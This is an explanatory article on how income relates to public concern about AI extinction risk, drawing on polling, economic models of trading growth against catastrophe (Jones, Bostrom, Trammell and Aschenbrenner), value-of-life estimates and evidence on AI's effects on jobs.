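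Even if hardship does lead people to rank AI lower, it could not account for AI's low ranking in the United States. In Echelon Insights' June survey, 19 percent of voters were struggling to pay for basic necessities, 36 percent could just manage, and 44 percent had money left over. Only 4 percent of all voters put AI in their top two issues. Even if all of them had money left over, they would make up just 9 percent of that group (4 divided by 44), so at least about nine in ten voters with money left over also left AI out. Hardship might still lower the figure among poorer voters, for example from 5 percent to 3 percent.

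### Is there a limit to how much people can worry?

The psychologist Elke Weber popularised the idea of a "finite pool of worry" in a 2006 paper on why global warming did not frighten people. If people have only so much capacity for worry, more concern about one danger leaves less for others. Weber pointed to farmers in Argentina, whose concern about the climate fell as their concern about political risk rose. Applied to AI, the theory implies that rent, food prices and war may use up that capacity. Poorer people, who already have more to worry about, would then have less left for worrying about extinction.

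Covid-19 was an unusually good test because it gave almost everyone a large new worry at once. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Concern about climate change barely fell, and even during the pandemic people rated climate change a bigger threat than Covid-19.

Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues (2023) measured worry and attention separately, using surveys and Twitter posts. As the pandemic took over, people paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. Those who grew more worried about Covid-19 also tended to grow more worried about the climate. A new threat seems to draw attention away from other problems without making people worry about them less.

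This fits The Argument's results well. A question about someone's top two issues is closer to a measure of attention, and because it allows only two answers, rising grocery prices can push AI off a voter's list without making that voter any less worried about it. Priorities can change, however. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, found that AI ranked only 29th out of 39 issues but had risen in importance more than any other over the previous year. In the same polling, as reported in Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*, nearly two-thirds of respondents said their lives had become less affordable. AI gained importance while people were feeling poorer, which doesn't fit easily with the theory that money troubles crowd it out. But much of the concern about AI was about jobs, and so was itself economic.

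### Do people see anything they could do?

People may also set a danger aside because they feel powerless against it. The communication researcher Kim Witte developed this idea in the 1990s to explain why frightening health campaigns sometimes fail. People who see a serious threat act on it if they believe that a response would work and that they could carry it out. Otherwise, they try to control their fear by avoiding the subject or making light of it.

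The evidence supports the first half of the theory better than the second. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) combined results from 127 papers, with about 27,000 participants, and found that frightening messages worked better when they included advice on what to do. But they found no conditions in which such messages backfired. Most of the studies concerned things a person can do alone, such as getting vaccinated, and individuals have no comparable way to protect themselves from a runaway AI.

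For AI, the evidence is indirect. The majorities for regulation suggest that most people can think of something the government might do, but they may struggle to find a candidate who would do it. In July 2026, 51 percent of American adults told Pew Research Center that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. If both candidates in a district offer much the same on AI, even a voter who expects extinction has little reason to choose between them on that issue, and may sensibly tell a pollster that healthcare matters more to their vote.

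In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent between early spring and summer 2026, while the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country did not rise. Opposition may have grown because residents know their town can refuse a data centre. But data centres also affect people directly, and in Echelon's poll most voters thought they strain the power grid and use too much water, so the change may owe as much to nearness as to a sense of control. To separate the two, a pollster could tell half of a sample about a specific, achievable measure against loss of control over AI, then see whether that half ranked AI higher than the other half did.

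People with less money and fewer political contacts may feel powerless more often. But a well-paid dentist has no more say than a receptionist over what OpenAI trains next, so if powerlessness explains the low ranking, the gap between rich and poor should be smaller than the scarcity theory predicts.

### The environmental precedent

Researchers have argued for decades about whether concern for the environment is a luxury. The theory behind that view comes from the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued in *The Silent Revolution* (1977) that people who grow up with economic and physical security take it for granted and turn to other goals, such as self-expression and quality of life. The standard test asked people to choose two of four national aims: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government and protecting free speech. Those who chose the last two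 counted as "postmaterialists". They were more common in rich countries and younger generations, and tended to support environmental causes.

Surveys suggest that concern for the environment does not depend on wealth. In 1992 Riley Dunlap and the Gallup organisation surveyed 24 countries, rich and poor, for the Health of the Planet study, and found widespread concern in both. *Global Concern for the Environment* (Dunlap and Mertig, 1995) showed that concern was higher in the poorer countries on most of the survey's measures. Dunlap and York reached a similar conclusion in 2008 from four sets of international surveys.

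Inglehart, drawing on data from 43 societies, answered that people come to care about the environment by two routes. Many people in poor countries face foul air and water, while concern in rich countries, where conditions are often better, depends more on values. Critics replied that this gave up the claim that people need prosperity before they can care. In *The Environmentalism of the Poor* (2002), the economist Joan Martinez-Alier went further, arguing that poor people often defend forests, rivers and land because they live off them. In the 1970s, Himalayan villagers in the Chipko movement hugged trees to stop loggers, and Brazilian rubber tappers fought ranchers for the forest in which they worked. Many of these people did not call themselves environmentalists, so a survey asking about "the environment" could easily have missed them.

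Other measures support Inglehart's view. Using international surveys from 1993 and 2000, Franzen and Meyer (2010) found more environmental concern in richer countries and among richer people within them. Their measure included willingness to pay higher prices or taxes and to accept a lower standard of living. Someone with no spare income may care a great deal and still be unwilling to pay. The same countries can therefore rank in opposite orders depending on whether a survey measures how serious people think a problem is or what they would give up to address it.

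The 2008 financial crisis let researchers study how concern about climate change shifted as incomes changed. In Pew's polls, the share of Americans who saw solid evidence of global warming fell from 71 percent in April 2008 to 57 percent in October 2009. Kahn and Kotchen (2011) found that when unemployment rose in a state, its residents searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment", and were less likely to say that warming was happening. Scruggs and Benegal (2012) blamed the recession for most of the decline in concern. But Mildenberger and Leiserowitz (2017), who interviewed the same Americans in 2008 and 2011, found little sign that people changed their views because of their own or their area's economic troubles. They thought it more likely that people had followed political leaders, as Republican politicians turned against climate policy in those years. Concern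 may therefore fall in a state where unemployment rises even if the residents who changed their views were not the unemployed ones.

This history is a reason to doubt that people must be comfortable before they can care about a large, slow danger like AI. But the parallel is limited, because the villagers could see the loggers coming, and many of the poor countries in Dunlap's surveys already had bad pollution. Extinction from AI would have no such visible damage beforehand, so people can't come to care about it through daily experience. The "environmentalism of the poor" may better describe how workers respond to scheduling software or lost contracts than how they respond to a forecast about superintelligence.

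### Do poorer people rank AI lower?

No public poll appears to offer usable results by income. The Annenberg survey breaks its results down by party, age and use of AI, but not income. The Argument reserves its full breakdowns for paying subscribers. Gallup publishes answers by household income, but only about three of its 1,200 respondents named technology, far too few to compare.

In Gallup's figures on what people rank first, people with household incomes under $50,000 named economic problems about as often (28 percent) as those with incomes of $100,000 or more (27 percent). Poorer respondents were more likely to name poverty, hunger or homelessness (11 percent to 4 percent). But richer respondents also focused on the economy, immigration and bad government rather than remote dangers.

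YouGov's survey shows how belief in AI extinction risk varies by income, but not how people rank that risk against other problems. Fifteen percent of people with family incomes under $50,000 named AI among the most likely causes of extinction, compared with 16 percent of the middle-income group and 21 percent of those on $100,000 or more. This pattern fits the claim that wealthier people are more concerned about AI risk, but the top group had only 242 people, and the six-point gap could easily be due to chance.

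To learn whether poorer people care less, a pollster would have to compare rich and poor respondents who hold the same belief about extinction. Otherwise a difference in what people have heard, or in what they think likely, could be mistaken for a difference in priorities. To have a good chance of telling 3 percent from 6 percent, the pollster would need about 750 people who expect extinction in each income group. If only 27 percent of voters expect it, finding that many would take more than 5,500 interviews in all.

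Such a poll should also ask people both to rate the danger from AI on its own and to rank it against other problems. If poorer people who think extinction possible rated the danger as serious as richer ones did but ranked it lower, the likely reason would be that they had used one of their two choices on rent. If they also rated it lower, that would be better evidence that they cared less. Interviewing the same people again after a job loss or a pay rise would help show whether money was the cause. Until someone does this, the American evidence fits "everyone ranks it low" better than "poorer people care less", mainly because so few well-off people rank it high.

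## Do poorer people have reason to accept more risk from AI?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones models a society with a technology that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone, and calculates how long people should keep running it. He concludes that people with little money, whether in the poorest countries or in the United States, would be "more willing to undertake gambles with their lives" than rich people.

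Repeating the calculation for people on different incomes strongly supports Jones's conclusion if everyone gets the same percentage growth and if the value of extra money falls quickly as people get richer. Both conditions are open to doubt, and the conclusion reverses if a poor worker's share of the growth is small enough.

### How the model works

In Jones's model, each year that AI runs, consumption (what people spend and use) grows at a rate g, and everyone dies with probability δ. Jones sets g at 10 percent, about five times normal American growth, and δ at 1 or 2 percent. He calls the risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only as illustrations.

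To weigh growth against death, he needs a common unit. Let u(c) be the well-being a person gets from a year of life with consumption c, and let u′(c) be the extra well-being from one more unit of consumption. Dividing the first by the second turns a year's well-being into an amount of money. Dividing again by c turns the money into years of consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c)

A typical American figure for a year of life is about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. An average American, in other words, values a year of life at about six years of consumption. Using AI is then worthwhile as long as

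δ · v(c) ≤ g

The left side is the expected loss from another year of AI and the right side is the gain, both as a share of a year's consumption. The size of the population and the weight people give to the future cancel out, because the growth and the danger affect the same people over the same period. For the average American, a 1 percent risk means an expected loss of 6 percent of consumption (0.01 × 6), which is less than the 10 percent gain. At a 2 percent risk, the expected loss is 12 percent, which is more than the gain, so AI should stay off.

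As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to money, and at some point they should switch AI off. With δ at 1 percent, that point comes when v reaches 10. How soon it comes depends on γ, a measure of risk aversion that describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being stays below a fixed ceiling however much people consume.

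The results depend heavily on γ and δ. With log utility, Jones found that people should run AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57 percent higher and the total risk has reached 4 percent. With γ at 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2 percent. If δ is 2 percent, they should never start, whatever the value of γ.

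### Half the average, the average and double

Jones's formulas imply separate figures for rich and poor people, though he did not publish them. With average American consumption set to 1, matching his starting value of 6 gives v(c) = 7c − 1 when γ is 2, and v(c) = 6 + ln c with log utility. The highest yearly risk a person should accept is g divided by v(c), where g is the growth rate, which the table assumes is 10 percent for everyone.

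| Consumption (US average = 1) | Log utility | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 8.9% |

With γ at 2, someone living on half the average should accept five times as much risk as someone living on twice the average, mostly because a 1 percent rise in consumption does the poorer person four times as much good. The two have similar amounts to lose, since a year of life is worth 5 units of well-being to the poorer person and 6.5 to the richer one. With log utility, a 1 percent rise in consumption does everyone the same good, so the acceptable risk barely changes with income.

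The gap is even clearer in how long each person would want AI to run. If γ is 2 and the risk is 1 percent a year, the person on double the average would never switch it on. The average person would run it for four and a half years, and the person on half the average would run it for more than eleven years, accepting a total risk of about 11 percent.

Jones wrote that very risk-averse people would be less willing to gamble, and in the last column this holds above average income. Below average income, the most risk-averse people, those with the highest γ, accept the most risk, because a high γ makes extra money extremely valuable to the poor but nearly worthless to the rich. The case for the trade-off claim is therefore strongest if people are very risk-averse, though its supporters don't usually describe the poor that way.

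### Who gets the growth?

In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, his institute at Stanford, Jones explained the result in everyday terms, saying, "Getting an extra thousand dollars is really valuable when you're poor". That is true, but people don't all gain the same number of dollars from growth. If everyone's consumption rises by 10 percent, a person living on $20,000 gains $2,000 and a person living on $80,000 gains $8,000.

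The worker on $20,000 might gain much less from AI than the average person. Suppose AI raises average consumption by 10 percent a year, but the worker's by only 2 percent. With γ at 2, the highest risk the worker should accept falls from 4 percent to 0.8 percent (0.02 divided by 2.5), about half of what the average person should accept for the full 10 percent. If AI lowers the worker's wages and nothing makes up for the loss, the worker should accept no risk.

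The worker has reason to accept more risk than the average person if growth is above a break-even point of about 4.2 percent, and less if it is below. With log utility, the break-even point is 8.8 percent, so the worker would need almost the full average gain to reach it. The trade-off claim therefore depends as much on whether AI is raising or lowering workers' pay as on anything in the theory.

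A more equal split would strengthen the claim. Suppose a government paid out the gains as an equal dividend of $4,000 each, or 10 percent of average consumption. The person on $20,000 would gain 20 percent and should accept a yearly risk of 8 percent with γ at 2, or 3.8 percent with log utility. The person on $80,000 would gain 5 percent and should accept 0.4 or 0.7 percent, respectively.

The growth must also exceed what would have happened without AI. Jones assumes that consumption does not grow when AI is off, but most economies grow without it. Tom Houlden's 2024 summary and extension of *The AI Dilemma* allowed for ordinary growth of 2 percent a year. In a case very close to log utility, with 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, this cut the best length of time to run AI from 37 years to 15. A worker whose pay would have risen by 2 percent anyway gains nothing for accepting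 the risk if it also rises by 2 percent with AI.

### The formula breaks down for very poor people

Jones's own equation creates a problem for his remark about the poorest countries. With γ at 2, v(c) is zero when consumption is one seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year, and negative below that. Taken literally, the equation implies that people below that level would be better off dead and should accept any level of risk, even for no growth. By Jones's rough figure, living standards in the least developed countries are about one fiftieth of the American level, far below that threshold.

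Jones noted that a year of life may not be worth less than a year's consumption, since a person who loses the year loses the consumption too. The formula gives a value below that limit for anyone who consumes less than about $11,400 a year, two sevenths of the American average. If the limit holds, even the poorest person should accept a yearly risk no higher than the growth rate, which is 10 percent in the example.

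The problem comes from fitting a curve to the average American and then applying it to people whose lives are very different. The general idea may still be right. With log utility, the formula still gives a sensible answer at one fiftieth of American consumption, where v is about 2.1 and the highest acceptable risk is 4.8 percent, nearly three times the American figure. But studying poor people directly is a better way to find out how they weigh money against danger.

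### What do people pay for safety?

Economists have studied this mainly through the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, scaled up to one death averted. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $930 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $9.3 million and could expect one fewer death. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019) gives $9.3 million as the US health department's central estimate, in 2014 dollars. The $930 was about 1.7 percent of national income per person.

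The estimate measures how much money people would trade for a small change in risk, not how much their lives matter. That amount depends on what they can afford. In some countries $930 is most of a year's income, and nobody living on that could spend $930 on so small a cut in risk and still buy enough food.

The trade-off claim depends on how quickly the value of a statistical life rises with income, which economists call its income elasticity. An elasticity of 1 means that a 1 percent rise in income raises the value by 1 percent, so rich and poor people give up the same share of their income for safety. Above 1, richer people give up a larger share, and safety is a luxury good in the strict sense. Robinson and colleagues found that recent reviews converged on an elasticity of about 0.8 for comparisons among rich countries and between 1.0 and 1.2 for poorer ones. Masterman and Viscusi, in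 *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, used surveys of what people say they would pay for safety, and estimated about 0.55 in richer countries and 1.0 in poorer ones.

These numbers don't fit the version of Jones's model in which the poor accept the most risk. With γ at 2, doubling consumption from half the American average to the average multiplies the money value of a year of life almost fivefold, while an elasticity of 1 would only double it. Log utility fits much better, since the same doubling multiplies the value by about 2.3, almost exactly what an elasticity of 1.2 predicts.

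Most of the gap between rich and poor disappears when the measured elasticities are used in Jones's rule, with v kept at 6 for the average American. With an elasticity of 1, everyone should accept the same yearly risk, 1.7 percent, in return for 10 percent growth. With an elasticity of 1.2, a person at half the American average should accept 1.9 percent, and people in a country at one fiftieth of the American level should accept 3.6 percent. With an elasticity of 0.8, the figure for comparisons among rich countries, the person at half the average should accept 1.5 percent, slightly less than the average person.

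This evidence gives the trade-off claim modest support for very poor countries and little or none for low-paid workers in rich ones, but it has serious weaknesses. Robinson and colleagues found only 26 studies from the 172 countries that had counted as low- or middle-income at some point in the previous 20 years, and several had significant limitations. Analysts usually fill the gap by taking a figure from a rich country and scaling it down. Pega, Momen and colleagues, in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (2026), estimated values for 182 of the World Health Organization's 194 member states and list their reliance on such scaling as a limitation. Scaled figures can't show how poor people feel about risk, because the analyst has to assume that to do the scaling.

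The choice of elasticity can greatly change estimates for poorer people. Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, pointed out that the 0.4 to 0.6 that American agencies typically use for changes over time gives nonsensical results for much poorer populations. In a country with one fiftieth of American income, about $1,160 a year, an elasticity of 0.5 implies that each person would pay about $136, more than a tenth of a year's income, to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, compared with about $19 at an elasticity of 1.

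The risks in these studies also differ from extinction. Many estimates come from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. A miner who takes such a job risks one life, and if the miner dies, the family still has the money the miner earned. Extinction would kill the family too. A poor parent could reasonably accept the first risk and refuse the second at any wage, and the wage data would not show this.

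### Safety as a luxury for whole societies

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) apply the idea of a luxury good to whole societies, writing that "safety is a luxury." They describe a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety as technology grows more powerful and more dangerous. Early on, people are poor and every bit of consumption matters to them, so the planner gives up nothing. Later, people are rich enough that consuming a little less hardly hurts, and they have more to lose. The planner then devotes a growing share of resources to safety, so the yearly risk of catastrophe rises and then falls.

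The risk falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of lasting survival only if γ is greater than 1. In an illustrative run with γ at 1.5 and a present risk of about 0.1 percent a year, the chance is roughly 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would avoid the risk from those ten years.

Jones treats growth as the benefit of accepting risk, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that growth can also reduce risk. In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that stagnation is not safe if any risky technology already exists, and that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high. Below that rate, there is no tradeoff between prosperity and survival, so a poor country that wants growth and a rich one that wants safety might support the same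 policy.

That optimistic result may not apply to AI. The 2024 version of the paper separates the danger of having a technology from the danger of developing it, and places Jones's model of AI in the second group. When the danger comes from development, the paper finds that speeding up could raise or lower long-term risk. It also assumes a planner who spends the new wealth wisely on everyone's behalf, though no such planner exists.

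Even if safety is a luxury good, poorer people still have a lot to lose. In the example where γ is 2, someone with half the average income loses five sixths as much well-being from losing a year of life as someone with the average income.

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, took AI's arrival as given and asked how much people should pay to make it safer. He valued an American life at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption, and assumed a one-off extinction risk of 1 percent over the next ten years, which spending could halve. He calculated that people who cared only about themselves should then spend 15.8 percent of national income on safety every year for the decade. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the average was 8.1 percent, though in a third of them the right amount was zero, usually because the risk was small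 and the spending ineffective. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, likewise concluded that a typical person would put substantial resources into reducing the risk, and in some cases would prefer that nobody built transformative AI.

When Jones halved the value of life in his model to $5 million, or 90 years of consumption, the best level of spending to reduce AI risk fell to 8.3 percent of income. Because the model measures everything in years of consumption, people in a poorer country who valued their lives at 90 years of their own consumption would still have reason to give up the same share of their income.

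But a poor country acting alone could not buy much safety. Jones assumes that spending a full year of American national income would remove half of the avoidable risk. Spending Malawi's national income would remove almost none of it. In Jones's model, the best amount to spend falls to zero when spending is a fifth as effective as in the main case. A poor country may therefore spend nothing on AI safety because its economy is too small to make a difference, however much its people fear extinction.

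### Longer lives

Jones found that longer lives could justify far more danger from AI than faster growth does. In a second version of his model, people face a single, immediate risk of extinction and choose between having AI permanently and never having it. With γ at 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent to raise growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. Infinite consumption would raise the limit only to 7.1 percent, because well-being has a ceiling. But if AI also halved the ordinary death rate, from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, the limit would rise to 29 percent. Extra years of life don't lose their value as extra money does, and they directly offset the risk of death.

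The prospect of AI lowering death rates looks like a powerful argument for accepting more risk in places where people die young. In Jones's model, a death rate of 2 percent a year means a life expectancy of 50. If AI halved that death rate and his other numbers stayed the same, the highest acceptable risk would be about 38 percent, compared with 5.5 percent if AI brought only growth. So in a poor country with high mortality, the best argument for accepting the risk depends more on better medicine than on higher income.

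However, that country might be able to halve its death rate without AI. Halving it would only bring it down to 1 percent, where Jones's richer society starts without AI. If clean water, vaccines and ordinary clinics could achieve this in the same time, the improvement shouldn't count as a benefit of AI. The comparison should then start from a death rate of 1 percent, and if AI added only growth, the limit would fall back to 4.9 percent.

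*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes the argument about longer lives much further. Nick Bostrom, whose warnings Crawford criticised in 2016, considers only the interests of people now alive. In his simplest model, they have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would give them about 1,400 by keeping their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching it therefore raises their life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. He compares the choice to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

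Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should, other things being equal, prefer an earlier AI launch, since they have less to lose and more to gain. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in average remaining years is much smaller because poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom finds that people there still have fewer years left on average.

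In the 1,400-year case, though, the difference between rich and poor is tiny. A person with 30 years left should accept a risk of up to 97.9 percent, and a person with 40 years left up to 97.1 percent. A smaller benefit would widen the difference. If AI added only 20 years to each life, the limits would be 40 and 33 percent.

All of this assumes that the treatments reach everyone. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the country leading AI development might benefit more than others, but his paper does not examine this. Unequal access could determine whether a poor person has reason to accept the risk. If someone with 30 years left had only a one-in-ten chance of getting the treatment that adds 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 40 percent to about 6 percent.

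People also care about more than their own survival. Bostrom grants that an old person might want AI launched later for a grandchild's sake, though he thinks young people's concern for their elders roughly balances this. His reasoning gives older people more reason to hurry than the young. But Olle Häggström, a 58-year-old Swedish mathematician, wrote in a Substack reply that the case for speeding up is "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

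Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tried, the best plan was to develop the technology quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before full use while researchers tested the actual system. He adds that his models do not imply any particular policy on their own.

### Choosing for other people

In Jones's basic model, everyone gains the same growth and runs the same risk, so it doesn't matter who decides. Outside the model, people's consumption and gains differ, so it matters a great deal. For example, with γ at 2, an engineer at an AI company who consumes twice the American average, and whose shares raise that consumption by 30 percent a year, should accept a yearly risk of up to 2.3 percent. The worker who consumes half the average and gains 2 percent should accept only 0.8 percent. If the true risk is 1.5 percent, the engineer has reason to go ahead and the worker has reason to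 object, which is the opposite of what the trade-off claim implies.

The choices of very rich founders are harder to explain. With γ at 2, a person who consumes a thousand times the average should accept a yearly risk of only about one in 70,000 for 10 percent growth. Some people building AI have publicly estimated a far higher risk and kept building it. They may think someone else would build it anyway, or want things that money doesn't measure. Jones told SIEPR that AI entrepreneurs may also be more tolerant of risk than the average person.

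The conflict can also run the other way. Suppose AI brought 10 percent growth to everyone, at a 3 percent yearly risk of extinction. If γ is 2, people on half the average income would have reason to accept that gamble, while people on average incomes would have reason to refuse it. A ban led by rich countries would deny the poorer group a gamble they had reason to want. But going ahead would force it on people with average incomes, because the risk of extinction can't be limited to one income group.

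Jones wrote in 2025 that the choices of AI labs have huge effects on other people, and that without intervention the outcome is almost certainly inefficient, meaning some other arrangement could leave some people better off and nobody worse off. He suggested looking at a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research. Compensation is another possibility. At a risk of 1.5 percent, the worker would need growth of 3.75 percent instead of 2 percent to have reason to accept it. That extra growth is worth $350 in the first year, while the engineer gains $24,000. A government could tax the engineer to pay the worker, but a worker in Malawi has no vote on how the United States taxes its AI companies.

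## What is AI doing to workers now?

AI's effect on low-paid workers' pay and jobs strongly affects how much danger they have reason to accept in return for economic growth. By late 2026, AI had harmed some groups of workers, but the damage was much smaller than talk of mass unemployment suggests. The best-documented losses are among freelance writers and translators, young people looking for a first office job, and call-centre staff. AI created jobs for the people who label data for AI companies, but those workers are harmed by low pay and the disturbing material they have to look at.

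Estimates of workers' exposure to AI are often confused with measurements of its effects. Exposure depends on which tasks AI could do, while measured effects are changes in jobs, hiring and pay that have already happened. A bookkeeper is highly exposed if a chatbot could do all of their tasks, but they may still have a job and get a pay rise.

### Which jobs are exposed?

Some of the most detailed worldwide estimates come from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) uses an ILO index built from nearly 30,000 tasks in Poland's official list of occupations. Each task has a score for how far generative AI could automate it, based on a survey of 1,640 workers, expert review and AI modelling. Each occupation then has an average score and a measure of how much its tasks' scores vary. If nearly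 all the tasks score high, as in much clerical work, the job is at risk of automation. If the scores are moderate and mixed, as for an office manager, AI is more likely to take over some tasks and help with the rest, which economists call augmentation.

Using a global model, the International Labour Organization (ILO) estimates that about 8 percent of jobs worldwide are at risk of automation and another 17 percent are candidates for augmentation. Total exposure rises with national income, from 11 percent of jobs in low-income countries to 20 percent in lower-middle-income, 25 percent in upper-middle-income and 34 percent in high-income countries. In January 2024 the International Monetary Fund published higher figures of 26 percent for low-income countries, 40 percent for emerging economies and 60 percent for advanced ones. The two organisations used different indexes and cut-offs, so the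 levels aren't comparable, but both found that exposure rises with income.

Rich countries are more exposed mainly because more of their people work in offices. Generative AI handles text and data well but can't do the physical work of farming, which employs a large share of workers in poor countries. In high-income countries, 17 percent of working women face automation risk, compared with about 11 percent of men, because women hold many of the clerical jobs. In low-income countries the figure is under 3 percent for both.

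People with similar education are similarly exposed to AI wherever they live. Gmyrek and colleagues found that 32.5 percent of graduates' jobs in low-income countries were exposed, not far below the 37.7 percent in high-income ones. But poor countries have few graduates, so exposure there is concentrated among better-off people. In Senegal, 30 percent of workers in the richest fifth of households have exposed jobs, compared with 6 percent in the poorest fifth. The researchers think displacement might even narrow income gaps, though only by lowering the incomes of some people in the upper half.

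The index probably overstates how much of the work in poorer countries AI could change, because surveys from 46 countries show that workers there do less analysis than workers with the same job title in richer countries. But it leaves out AI built into robots, which could make factory and warehouse workers more exposed than they appear. It also dates from 2025, and AI systems have become much more capable since then.

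### Less exposed, but less protected

An insurance clerk who loses a job to software can usually claim unemployment benefit in Denmark, but may have only relatives to fall back on in Senegal. According to the ILO's *World Social Protection Report 2024–26*, about 86 percent of people in high-income countries have at least one kind of social protection, such as a pension or sickness benefit, compared with fewer than 10 percent in low-income countries. The ILO has also warned that even small-scale automation could destabilise vulnerable sectors where labour protections are weak (UN News, 2025).

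Poorer countries may also get the losses before the benefits. Clerks whom software could replace usually work at connected computers already. Among graduates in low-income countries whose jobs are at risk of automation, 72 percent have internet access. But many of the workers AI could help are offline. For example, shop assistants could use it to track stock or answer customers' questions. They make up 6.7 percent of workers in Poland and 5.1 percent in Guinea-Bissau, but nearly all of those in Poland have internet access, compared with only 4.3 percent in Guinea-Bissau. Across the countries with data, about 67 million of the 442 million jobs that AI could augment lack internet access.

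Poor countries have few office jobs, but those jobs are disproportionately important. Clerical work brought many women in today's rich countries into steady employment, and Gmyrek and colleagues worry that AI could close that route elsewhere before it has fully opened. Layoff counts would miss a young woman in Bamako who never gets a bank job because the bank stopped creating them.

### The missing American office jobs

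The largest recent estimate of lost work comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, an American research group, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the researchers projected the 2005–2019 growth trend in white-collar employment to the present and compared it with actual employment. The trend would have produced about 33.4 million jobs, but there are about 31.9 million, so 1.5 million are "missing". The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place" rather than being laid off.

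White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Had white-collar employment followed its earlier trend, it would now be about 800,000 above its April 2023 level. Just over half of the resulting shortfall of about 1.5 million is therefore jobs that were never created.

The size of that second part depends on the trend. A gap of 1.5 million is about 4.5 percent of the expected total. If the trend starts from actual employment at the end of 2019, the entire gap would appear if growth were only about two-thirds of a percentage point a year slower than before. An ageing workforce could account for some of that slowdown, even if software had no effect.

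The researchers caution that AI may not explain the whole shortfall. Higher interest rates discouraged hiring, and many companies had taken on too many people during the pandemic. The timing supports their caution, since the fall began only five months after the release of ChatGPT, when few employers had reorganised work around it. Later losses are easier to connect to AI, but the total doesn't separate them from the earlier ones.

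RAISE US also has a stake in the subject. Boak (2026) reported in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that the organization started with more than $500 million and that its partners include Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation. That is a reason to check the method, which anyone can do because it is simple.

A narrower comparison in the same report is better evidence. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed across the broader economy. High interest rates could explain a general fall in hiring, but they don't obviously explain why beginners lost ground mainly where employers use AI. The drop is modest. If the average share had been 20 percent, for example, it would have fallen to between 18.4 and 19.4 percent.

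Some of the newest figures, however, show job openings rising in fields that seem among the most vulnerable to AI. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reported that American employers had 214,000 more openings in October 2026 than in September. Openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, so they must have fallen overall in the rest of the economy. Layoffs stayed near historic lows, at 1 percent of workers a month. But the hiring rate did not change, even though openings rose.

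### Why some studies find an effect and others don't

In June 2026 the Budget Lab at Yale University found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment or unemployment, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). An ILO review published the same month concluded that large-scale displacement remained limited, even though AI was changing how people worked. These results count against the claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment.

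Researchers at Stanford University did find an effect in a 2025 study of payroll records, which looked at a much smaller group. Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by around 13 percent relative to workers of the same age in less exposed ones, even after they accounted for conditions at each firm. In an August 2026 update, with data up to June, young workers in exposed jobs were still behind, largely because employers were hiring fewer of them. The researchers call the new results early and descriptive, and don't present them as proof that AI is the cause.

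Both findings could be right. Suppose that young people in the most exposed occupations make up 2 percent of all workers. A 13 percent shortfall among them would lower total employment by about a quarter of 1 percent. A study of the whole labour market could easily miss a drop that small among ordinary ups and downs, even if young people applying for those jobs were struggling to get hired.

Workers themselves also report few job losses to AI. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had YouGov survey 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9 percent reported a promotion that they connected with AI, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Three percent of the sample is fewer than 40 people. Workers often don't know why an employer let them go, and a question about lost jobs doesn't cover people who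 were never hired.

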